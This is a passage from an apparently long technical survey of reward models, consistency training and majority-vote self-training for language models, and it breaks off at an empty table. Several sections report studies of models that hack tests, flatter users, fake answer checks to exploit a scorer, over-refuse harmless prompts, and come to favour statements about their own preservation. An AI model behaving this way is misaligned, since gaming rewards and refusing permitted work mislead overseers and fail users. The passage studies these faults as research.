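Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging maths solutions, identifying truthful answers, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked as well as fine-tuning on the datasets' reference labels and better than using crowdsourced human labels. They also used ICM's labels to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This reward model scored about 75% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. A reward model trained on human labels scored about 72%. The assistant trained with the ICM reward model won about 60% of comparisons with one trained with the human-supervised reward model.

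These results are strong, and the researchers checked them against labels that the search never used. The results probably depend on what the model learned in pretraining. If the model already represents the difference between sound and unsound solutions, labels that follow this difference will be easy to predict from each other. ICM can only bring out knowledge that the model already has. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, an arbitrary preference with no reason to be salient to the model, ICM did no better than chance. ICM also has to fit many examples into one prompt, which makes it hard to use with long inputs.

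Training could also fail on the coat problem by marking every 96-dollar solution correct and every 100-dollar solution wrong, since those labels don't contradict each other. If the mistaken method is more natural for the model, this labelling could be more predictable than the correct one.

### Making a model's two judges agree

A language model can contain more than one judge. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and the trained policy implies a reward for each answer:

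$$\beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

The same model can also give its preference when prompted as a judge. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared these two sets of preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had trained on its own judgments. The two sets disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

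Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), adds a penalty for disagreement. Let $P$ be the implied reward's preference, as a probability distribution over the two answers, and $Q$ the prompted judge's. When $P$ gives either answer a probability above 0.7, training minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q)$$

with $P$ held fixed. The divergence pulls $Q$ toward $P$, and the entropy $H(Q)$ is lowest when $Q$ is certain, which prevents the two from settling on 50-50 as the second CCS term does. A matching term pulls $P$ toward $Q$ when $Q$ is confident. The policy then learns only from pairs on which both judges pick the same winner. So if the implied reward puts 80% on the 96-dollar solution and the judge puts 55% on the 100-dollar one, the judge moves toward 96.

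After three rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-rewarding training left it at 10.7%, and training with an external reward model raised it to 15.9%. Agreement between the judges explained only part of the gain, since the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7% in the last round when the researchers removed the consistency penalty. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, hardly changed.

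Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy as well as consistency, using RewardBench. Verdicts on which the two judges agreed were more accurate than either judge's verdicts alone. With the instruction-tuned Mistral, the accuracy of these shared verdicts rose from round to round under SCIR and fell without it. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out pairs without a valid verdict, such as ties, so the methods were scored on different sets of pairs. The pairs on which the judges agreed may also have been easier.

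### Making verdicts agree over time

A judge can also train on agreement with its own earlier verdicts. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, have a judge compare the same two answers eight times in each training iteration. Each verdict is $+1$ for one answer or $-1$ for the other. The pseudo-label is

$$\hat{y}^{(n)} = \text{sign}\big(s_{\text{online}} + s_{\text{memory}}\big)$$

where $s_{\text{online}}$ is the average of the current eight verdicts and $s_{\text{memory}}$ is the average of the pseudo-labels from earlier iterations. The judge earns 1 for a verdict that matches the pseudo-label and loses 1 for a mismatch. Verdicts that match earn a further 0.1 if the written critiques behind them are among the most similar to the others.

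The memory makes the labels stable but also hard to correct. If every past pseudo-label is $+1$, then $s_{\text{memory}} = 1$, and the current average can't be lower than $-1$. If seven of eight verdicts reverse, the current average is $-0.75$ and the label doesn't change. If all eight reverse, the label drops to zero, which suspends the reward for that pair. The label can become negative only after that.

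ConsistRM raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%. Training on the human labels instead gave 72.5%, and a plain majority vote gave 71.7%. Without the memory term, ConsistRM's accuracy was 70.4%, slightly below the untrained judge's. The pseudo-labels matched the human labels 80% of the time at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps.

Human labels helped choose the training data, although Liang and colleagues present their method as training without human annotations. They removed every example on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label, which left only examples the judge got wrong at least once. A developer with no labels couldn't select examples this way.

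### Making verdicts agree across rules

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, look at judges that apply a long list of rules, as in Constitutional AI. They used a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's model spec and 500 scenarios, most of them conversations between a user and an assistant. A judge can consider the whole list at once, or one rule at a time in separate calls. If breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, then the verdict on the full list should satisfy

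$$Y_C(s) = \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

where $C$ is the ruleset, $s$ is the scenario, and each verdict is 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation.

All six judges often broke this equation, almost always because they were more lenient when they saw the full ruleset. In one scenario, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw the full ruleset. When the judges gave a verdict on every rule within a single response, their overall verdict almost always matched those individual verdicts, so checking for agreement within one response would have missed the problem.

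The researchers then trained one of the judges, Gemma-4-31B, with reinforcement learning. The reward for a full-list verdict was the estimated probability that it matched the maximum of the original model's separate verdicts. Inconsistency on held-out scenarios fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the judge's full-list verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, so most of the improvement came from changes to the full-list verdicts.

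Liao and colleagues report this as a gain in consistency, not accuracy, because the ruleset has no answer key. They note that training the individual verdicts to match the full-list ones would be equally valid. The choice matters because a false alarm on any one rule can raise the maximum. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each of 57 rules, it would flag 68% of scenarios that break no rule. Training the full-list verdict to match would then make the judge more consistent but less accurate. If instead the separate verdicts are right and the full list causes errors, the same training would improve accuracy.

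### The case for consistency

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it misses cases where a model plausibly describes its behaviour in one conversation but acts differently in another. Detecting the conflict requires comparing outputs from different prompts. Their argument builds on *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, a position paper that several of them wrote for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. They add that a model can generate both sides of the comparison itself, so the training data don't need hand labels. Users also receive the resulting explanations as ordinary model output.

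Self-CTRL trains a model's descriptions of its behaviour to match what it does, or its behaviour to match the descriptions. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate 100 biased coins. For 50 of them, the training data included both coin flips and the true probability of heads. For the other 50, it included only flips, and the model couldn't state the bias reliably. The researchers then rewarded the model for stating a bias that predicted its own simulated flips on 40 of those coins.

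$R^2$ measures how well the model's stated biases match the true ones. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. On the 40 coins, $R^2$ rose from −0.40 to 0.60. On the 10 coins left out of this training, it reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model given the true biases of the other 90. Training for agreement improved accuracy here because the model had learned its flips from real data. The flips already reflected the true biases, and the training moved the model's statements toward them.

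In a second experiment, a model stated its rules for handling sensitive requests, and a jury of language models scored whether its responses followed them. Training the model's behaviour to match its rules cut the success rate of harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, from 15% to 0.5%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 10%.

Training the model's stated rules to match its behaviour made them much better predictors of what it would refuse. But the training could also remove a conflict between a rule and the model's behaviour by weakening the rule. In one example, a user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The original model complied, and its consistency score was 0 out of 1. After training, it still complied, but its stated rule for such requests now covered only unrelated harms such as credit-card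 hacking, and the score was 1.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge these easy solutions. A model that says it refuses everything, and then does, is perfectly consistent. Their models also tended to settle on rules as vague as "be safe", which almost any response can satisfy. To avoid this, they needed structured prompts, extra rewards, limits on how far the model could drift, and test requests on both sides of each rule.

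### When agreement entrenches a fault

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, ran the most direct test of how consistency training affects already faulty models. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, producing 108 misaligned models. They applied seven consistency methods and measured each fault before and after.

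Five of the methods generate pseudo-labels by keeping the answer the model gives the highest probability, reranking answers from several sampling procedures, keeping answers that agree across formats, having the model revise a draft, or having it grade its own answer. The other two train the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. One, activation consistency training (ACT), matches the model's internal activations, and the other matches its written answers.

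The effects depended strongly on the fault:

| Fault | Example | Share of runs in which the fault became less common | Average change with ACT, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Writing code that only passes the known tests | 63% | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | Broad harmful behaviour after narrow training on risky advice | 72% | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | Rating a restaurant by whether the review mentions "ambiance" | 50% | +9.5 |
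| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem | 25% | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani derive a condition for when a fault spreads in methods that sample several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is faulty. If $\eta(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and the risk grows or stays the same as the number of samples $k$ grows. If $\eta(s)$ never rises, both results reverse. This happens because a larger $k$ pushes the top score upward.

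Suppose 60% of a policy's answers to the coat problem are 96, which is wrong, and the rest are 100, which is correct. We sample three answers and select the one with the highest score. If the score is always higher for 96, the selected answer is wrong unless all three samples are 100, so the error rate is $1 - 0.4^3 = 93.6\%$. If the score is always higher for 100, the selected answer is wrong only when all three samples are 96, so the error rate is $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate stays at 60%.

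In the experiments, however, $\eta(s)$ was mostly flat, varying by less than 10 percentage points, so selection should have made little difference. For reward hacking, training on a single sample, with no selection, worked about as well as choosing among up to 16 samples. Africa and Mani conclude that producing pseudo-labels by itself changes the model, because the labels follow a different distribution from the model's usual answers.

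This can happen simply through greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step. Suppose a model hacks its tests in 60% of its answers, in many different ways, while its honest solutions all look alike. Greedy decoding might then return the honest solution every time, and training on it would reduce the hacking. But if the model's sycophantic answers all follow one template, greedy decoding would return that template. The evidence partly fits this explanation. Label distributions from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, and the sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise.

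To separate the two effects, the researchers trained models on one greedy answer per prompt, without any scoring. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, but sycophancy fell by only 0.7. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the method chose the model's most probable answer from several, and by 7.8 points when the model revised its drafts. This suggests that pseudo-labelling alone accounts for much of the drop in reward hacking, while choosing or revising answers increases sycophancy. The researchers call the causal account incomplete.

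The rise in sycophancy isn't specific to models that score themselves, because choosing answers with an external reward model produced the same pattern. It was also concentrated in base models, averaging 19.8 points for the Llama models compared, while their instruction-tuned versions showed almost no change. Earlier work found that ACT reduces sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers to prompts without the cue are usually fine. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so the training target already contained the fault. The researchers created all the faults by fine-tuning, so naturally occurring ones may respond differently.

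### From a few questions to all of them

Consistency checks usually cover only a few verdicts at a time. CCS compares a statement with its negation, and ICM's contradiction count covers pairs of labels. Larger sets of questions can expose errors that these checks miss. A judge that accepts 96 dollars as the coat's original price passes the negation test, but if it also works out that 20% off 96 is 76.80, its verdicts conflict with the sale price of 80. In practice, nobody can check every combination of questions.

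Small checks are sometimes provably enough to show that a judge is consistent. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is consistent on every pair but not on all three. If a judge compares every pair of answers in a collection without ties, checking every triple is enough, because any longer cycle of preferences includes three answers that form a cycle themselves. But if it compares only some pairs, it could produce a ring of 100 preferences in which any 99 are compatible but all 100 are not. So no fixed size of check works for every set of questions.

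A judge trained to be consistent on small sets of rules might also be consistent on large ones, since a network doesn't produce its verdicts arbitrarily. Liao and colleagues found that inconsistency in the judges they tested rose with the size of the ruleset, from roughly 10–30% of scenarios for two rules to 40–80% for all 57, but those judges had not been trained for consistency on small sets. Pres and colleagues found that their training improved consistency on categories of request that the model hadn't trained on, but they didn't test requests designed to expose conflicts. With 57 rules, a developer could sample or even fully check the 1,596 pairs and 29,260 triples, but there are about $10^{17}$ possible subsets, too many to check in full. Whether training on small sets makes a judge consistent on large ones is still an open question.

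## Where the reward is fitted and where it is used

An error rate is always an average over some set of prompts and answers, and so is a consistency rate. The sampling distribution, written $\mu$ here, determines which prompts and answers count and how much. For one prompt $x$, if $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the scorer's estimate, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\,|\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)|$$

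Suppose a scorer is off by 0.01 on most solutions to the coat problem but overrates any solution that ends with a fake check of its answer by 0.8. If 1% of the sampled solutions have a fake check, the average error is 0.018. Training a policy on these scores makes fake checks more common. Once half of the policy's solutions have one, the average error rises to 0.41, although the scorer hasn't changed. A judge's measured error rates also go out of date when the mix of outputs it judges changes.

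A sampling distribution covers a policy $\pi$ if it can produce every answer that the policy gives. A common measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the two probabilities:

$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

The average error under the policy is at most $C$ times the average error under $\mu$. In the example, fake checks became 50 times more common, so the error could have grown up to 50-fold. It grew 23-fold. If the policy gives an answer that $\mu$ never produces, $C$ is infinite and the measured error puts no limit on the error under the policy.

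Poor coverage can also get worse during training. *Projected Off-Policy Q-Learning (POP-QL) for Stabilizing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Roderick et al., 2023) describes a feedback loop in which value estimates are inaccurate where data are scarce, the policy moves toward actions whose value is overestimated, and the data then cover even less of what the policy does. Frequently collecting new data from the current policy can break the loop, but a developer with a fixed dataset can't do that.

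### Bootstrapped values on and off the policy

Value models, which build their targets from their own later estimates, have a guarantee when the data are on-policy. It applies to linear models, which multiply fixed features of a situation by adjustable weights. Temporal-difference training of such a model settles at a fixed point $\hat V$, where further training no longer changes the weights on average. If $V$ is the true value and $V_{\text{best}}$ is the closest that the model can get to it, then

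$$\|\hat V - V\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|V_{\text{best}} - V\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the root-mean-square error over the situations that the policy visits. At a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, bootstrapping can make the error up to 100 times larger than the best possible fit, but no worse. The proof relies on the fact that, under on-policy sampling, the next situations have the same distribution as the current ones. Moving one step ahead therefore can't increase the average size of an error, and the discount shrinks it.

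This argument fails for off-policy data, because a step can lead from situations that are common in the data to situations that are rare in it. *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) shows that the error can then be arbitrarily large. Its example has two situations, A and B, with true values of 1 and 1.05. From either one, the next situation is equally likely to be A or B. The model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $w$ for A and, in one version, $1.051w$ for B. It can't match both values exactly, but $w = 1$ comes within 0.001.

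Solving for the fixed point gives these predictions:

| Share of samples from A | Predicted value of A (true value 1) | Predicted value of B (true value 1.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (on-policy) | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| 71% | 3.68 | 3.86 |
| 71.1% | 10.5 | 11.0 |

If the share of samples from A rises slightly further, the predictions grow without limit. Raising $w$ by 1 raises the prediction for A by 1, but it raises the target for A by $0.99 \times (1 + 1.051)/2 = 1.015$. Samples from A therefore increase any error in $w$, while samples from B reduce it. At a share of about 71%, the two effects cancel, and training no longer pulls $w$ back toward 1.

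Both situations here appear often in the data, unlike in the example with a missing step in the discussion of Bellman errors. The problem comes from skewed sampling combined with a tiny flaw in the model, which can't represent the values exactly. If it could predict $1.05w$ for B, the fixed point would be correct at every share in the table.

The example shows that a good model and a training run that converges don't guarantee accurate values. It doesn't show that off-policy training usually fails, because it is contrived and the worst errors occur in a narrow range of shares. Kolter also proved an error bound for a restricted set of off-policy distributions and proposed reweighting the data so that its distribution falls within that set. Roderick and colleagues note that his algorithm was almost never used in practice because each update required solving a computationally demanding optimisation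 problem, and they developed a version that needs less computation.

### Low average error, high regret

An ordinary reward model doesn't bootstrap, so Kolter's result doesn't apply to it. But optimising a policy against it can still go wrong. The usual measure of the damage is regret, which is the true average reward of the best possible policy, $\pi^*$, minus that of the policy actually chosen, $\hat\pi$. Writing $J$ for true average reward, and supposing that $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest average score,

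$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|\hat r - r| + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|\hat r - r|$$

This holds because the scorer can rate $\hat\pi$ above $\pi^*$ only if it underrates $\pi^*$, overrates $\hat\pi$, or both. Regret therefore depends on the scorer's errors on these two policies' answers. The developer measures error on a different distribution, $\mu$, and knows neither policy when collecting the data.

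*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that low error in training does not guarantee low regret. For example, suppose correct answers have a true reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, and the scorer is exact except that it gives 1.1 to one wrong answer. If that answer has probability $\delta$ under $\mu$, the average error is $1.1\delta$, which meets any positive limit the developer sets if $\delta$ is small enough. But the policy with the highest average score gives that answer every time, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

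With full coverage, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. If every answer has probability at least $m$ under $\mu$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, no single error can exceed $\varepsilon/m$, so the regret is at most $2\varepsilon/m$. This bound is useless in practice for language models. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and no scorer has an average error that small.

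### One bad answer in a hundred

Even a small change in a policy can make a rare error matter. Suppose that 40% of a policy's answers to the coat problem are correct. The scorer ranks some wrong answers, which make up 1% of all answers, above every correct one, and ranks the other wrong answers below every correct one. On random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it picks the correct one 98.3% of the time.

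Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With $N = 64$, the chance that the batch contains at least one of the overrated answers is $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or about 47%, and if it does, a wrong answer wins. For any $N$, the result is correct if the batch contains a correct answer and no overrated one, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.59^N$:

| Samples $N$ | Selected answer is correct | Largest possible KL divergence from the policy (nats) |
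|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.6 |
| 8 | 91% | 1.2 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 53% | 3.2 |
| 512 | 0.6% | 5.2 |

The last column gives the divergence between single samples and selected ones, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single sample, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ samples, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, which gives a divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The divergence between the answers themselves can't be larger than this. Because the density never exceeds $N$, selection makes an answer at most $N$ times more common.

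In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty is supposed to prevent this kind of drift, but the right strength for it, $\beta$, depends on the scorer's errors. Suppose ordinary wrong answers score 0, correct answers 1 and the overrated answers 2. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives overrated answers 99.8% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives overrated answers 13% of the time and correct answers 72%. With $\beta = 1$, overrated answers fall to 4%, but correct answers also fall to 62%.

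### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, fitted smaller proxy models to its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising, while its gold score rose, peaked and fell. Because the gold scores came from a model, these curves don't measure error against true labels.

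More recent work has found the same pattern when answers are checked against an answer key. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for each problem in GSM8K. When a reward model chose the answer, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples.

Their remedy is to lower the rewards of unfamiliar answers, on the assumption that the reward model is least reliable there. They train a small network $P$ to predict the reward model's internal state $T$ on the policy's ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those in its training data, so they subtract its error from the reward:

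$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This approach is called pessimism, because it treats uncertainty about an answer as a reason to expect less from it. Training $P$ requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels. Yu and colleagues trained it only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it there, on MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. At 512 samples, the accuracies were:

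| Method of choosing the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring reward | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty more than reversed the loss, bringing accuracy to 81.1%, above the reward model's own peak of 79.3%. But on the other two datasets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, and the penalty helped largely by reducing the influence of a poor reward model. A developer also needs some true labels to set the penalty's weight, because the best value isn't obvious in advance. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples ranged from 72.5% at a weight of 0.2 to 81.0% at 0.8.

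Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear setting, that the penalised choice beats ordinary best-of-N. As $N$ grows, the penalised choice's shortfall from the best answer in the batch becomes negligible relative to that answer's reward. They acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. The method depends, among other things, on bad answers looking unusual. If most of a policy's attempts at the coat problem end in 96 dollars, that answer is familiar and the penalty does not discourage it.

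### What a benchmark score predicts

Reward-model benchmarks have their own sampling distribution, which usually consists of answers from many different models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factuality, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four.

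For best-of-N sampling, a reward model's benchmark score predicted downstream performance well. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven downstream tests. The correlation between benchmark score and average downstream performance was 0.87.

Benchmark scores were much less closely related to performance in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this stage. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but among reward models that matched the policy, all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model, such as Llama Instruct, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. It also dropped when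 the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Other benchmarks had the same weakness.

These results are consistent with how far each method can move from the starting policy. Best-of-16 stays within 1.8 nats of it, while PPO updates the policy repeatedly and can go further. That doesn't explain why a shared base model matters so much, and the experiments don't isolate the cause. The paper's practical advice is to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and apply it to one's own base model and prompts, rather than download the model itself.

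*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well reward models adapt to individual users, shows less agreement even for best-of-N. Its rankings of reward models had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two older personalisation benchmarks had lower correlations, from 0.03 to 0.14. All of these coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as they would be in a ranking of six models, so they are probably too imprecise to help much in judging which benchmark is best.

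### Refreshing the reward model

The direct way to handle a changing policy is to collect its new answers, label them and retrain the reward model. Labeling is expensive, so one alternative is to reuse old labels. Krishna and Sahoo (*Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, 2024) tried this in a small experiment with GPT-2. They retrained the reward model on the stored preference pairs that most resembled the policy's current answers. After two rounds, their policies won 53% to 59% of comparisons with a policy trained in the ordinary way on the same number of examples. This is weak evidence, because an AI judge decided the winners and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

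Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use new answers without new labels. Their method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output, which estimates the average score of the current policy's answers to each prompt. It works as follows:

1. The policy generates a group of answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Answers that score clearly above the estimated average become positive examples, and those clearly below become negative ones. The rest are discarded.
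3. Training pushes the scores of the positive examples up and those of the negative examples down.
4. The updated reward model scores the answers again, and the policy trains on the new scores.

The reward model's average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% after training on answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, and to 76.7% with a smaller Qwen2.5 policy. Further training on stored preference pairs gave 76.4%. When the researchers kept the Qwen3 policy fixed, so that its answers came from the same distribution throughout, accuracy reached only 76.5%. This suggests that training the reward model on answers from the policy as it changes helps, although the differences are small.

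The method also depends on the learned average. Replacing it with each group's actual mean score reduced accuracy to about 69%, well below the starting point.

The labels here are still pseudo-labels. In the best-of-64 example, the overrated 1% of answers would have the highest scores, so SAVE would treat them as positive examples and raise their scores further. Wang and colleagues argue that policy training helps by producing answers that expose the reward model's errors, but finding such an answer doesn't help by itself if its label contains the same error.

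The benchmarks can't settle this, because their answers don't come from the policy being trained. A reward model could score higher on all six and still get worse at judging the policy's own answers. Wang and colleagues ran a more relevant test by training a new policy with the refreshed reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.2%, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained with the original reward model. The judge was another language model, GPT-4.1-mini.

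### When the policy supplies the comparisons

On-policy data have a further weakness, even if the labels are independent and accurate, because the labeller compares only answers that the policy generates. If the policy's good answers always share some irrelevant feature, the labels can't show whether the labeller prefers the quality or the feature.

For example, suppose a Bradley-Terry reward model scores an answer as $aq + bk$, where $q$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a poor one, and $k$ is 1 if the answer contains a certain keyword and 0 otherwise. If all of the policy's good answers contain the keyword and none of its poor ones do, a good answer always outscores a poor one by $a + b$. A fit with $a = 3$ and $b = 0$ therefore has the same loss as one with $a = 0$ and $b = 3$. Telling these fits apart requires good answers without the keyword or poor answers with it, which on-policy sampling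 won't provide even if it covers everything the policy does.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a training pair.

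In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. Human labellers produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. The imbalance in GPT-4.1's labels did not come from a preference for the keyword, since GPT-4.1 chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when it compared answers with similar content. The reward model still learned to favour the keyword, and gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of pairs with similar content.

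Before reinforcement learning, 19.4% of the policy's answers mentioned "AI". After PPO, almost all of them did, and the same was true after DPO, which trains on the pairs directly. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share from 20% to 60%. The answers also won more comparisons against the original policy's, so a developer tracking only quality would have seen steady improvement. In further best-of-N tests, the researchers replaced the keyword with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements favouring the model's own preservation, and all nine became more common.

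Hahm and colleagues tried four external reward models that scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar, but best-of-N sampling still increased the keyword's frequency. The reward models correctly scored the answers with "AI" higher, because the policy had no good answers without it. This matches Africa and Mani's general condition that selection spreads a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it. Even when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, best-of-16 tripled its frequency, from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the answers were equally good, the keyword didn't spread.

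A biased dataset can also affect a policy that didn't produce it. The researchers fitted reward models to the same pairs, then used those reward models to train two ordinary models that had no link between quality and the keyword. From each starting model to its checkpoint with the best win rate, mentions of "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are much smaller than the original one, so most of the original effect probably required the policy's own link between the keyword and quality.

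Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" into an ordinary preference dataset, fitted reward models to the mixtures, and used them for best-of-N sampling. Even when the biased pairs made up only 5% of the data, the keyword spread about as much as with the original tampered dataset. This is probably because only pairs whose answers differ in the keyword carry information about it. If the other 95% rarely do, they provide little evidence against the bias despite their number.

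Repeatedly retraining the reward model on newly labelled answers made little difference in the first three rounds, but by the fifth the keyword was spreading much more slowly. By then the best policies mentioned "AI" in nearly every answer, so both answers in most new pairs contained it and the preference data became less one-sided. With retraining, however, quality also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features had a similar trade-off. They held the keyword's share to 59% and 67%, but their policies' best win rates against the original were 64% and 70%, compared with over 90% for a third design under which the keyword came to dominate.

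Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a policy's answers to a prompt form two clusters with different rewards. The test identified some of the affected prompts, but its false-positive rate was 56%. They deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the policy, and it is still unknown whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to cause the same effect.

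## Rewarding the model's own majority answer

Majority-vote training uses the policy's most common answer to a question as the answer key and needs no judge or reward model. It requires only a way to extract final answers and check whether they match, so it suits maths better than essays.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their answers. It reports results close to those of training on the same questions with true labels. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) used the same majority-answer reward on ordinary training sets and continued training until performance broke down.

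### Hard and soft rewards

Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy generates $K$ answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and computes $p_a$, the share of the $K$ that end in answer $a$.
3. The most common answer, $m = \arg\max_a p_a$, becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Each answer gets a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.
5. The updated policy generates new answers, which produce new labels.

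If $a_i$ is the final answer of the $i$-th attempt, the hard and soft versions of the reward are

$$r_i^{\text{hard}} = \mathbf{1}[a_i = m], \qquad r_i^{\text{soft}} = p_{a_i}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy makes 20 attempts at the coat problem. Nine end in 96 dollars, which is wrong, eight in 100, which is correct, and three in other prices, all different. The hard reward is 1 for 96 and 0 for everything else. The soft reward is 0.45 for 96, 0.40 for 100 and 0.05 for each of the others.

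Most algorithms subtract the group's average reward before the update. The average hard reward is 0.45, so 96 becomes more likely and all other answers less likely. The average soft reward is 0.37, so 96 and 100 both become more likely at first. But 96 gains more, and once the rare answers have gone, 100 becomes less likely too. If the split is then 53% to 47%, for example, the average soft reward is 0.50, which is above the 0.47 that 100 receives.

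### When more samples make the label worse

For voting to help, the policy's most common answer has to be correct, but its probability can be below one half. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.45, another has 0.40, and the remaining 0.15 is spread thinly over many others. With ties broken at random, the chances of each answer winning the vote are approximately:

| Answers sampled | The 0.45 answer wins | The 0.40 answer wins |
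|---|---|---|
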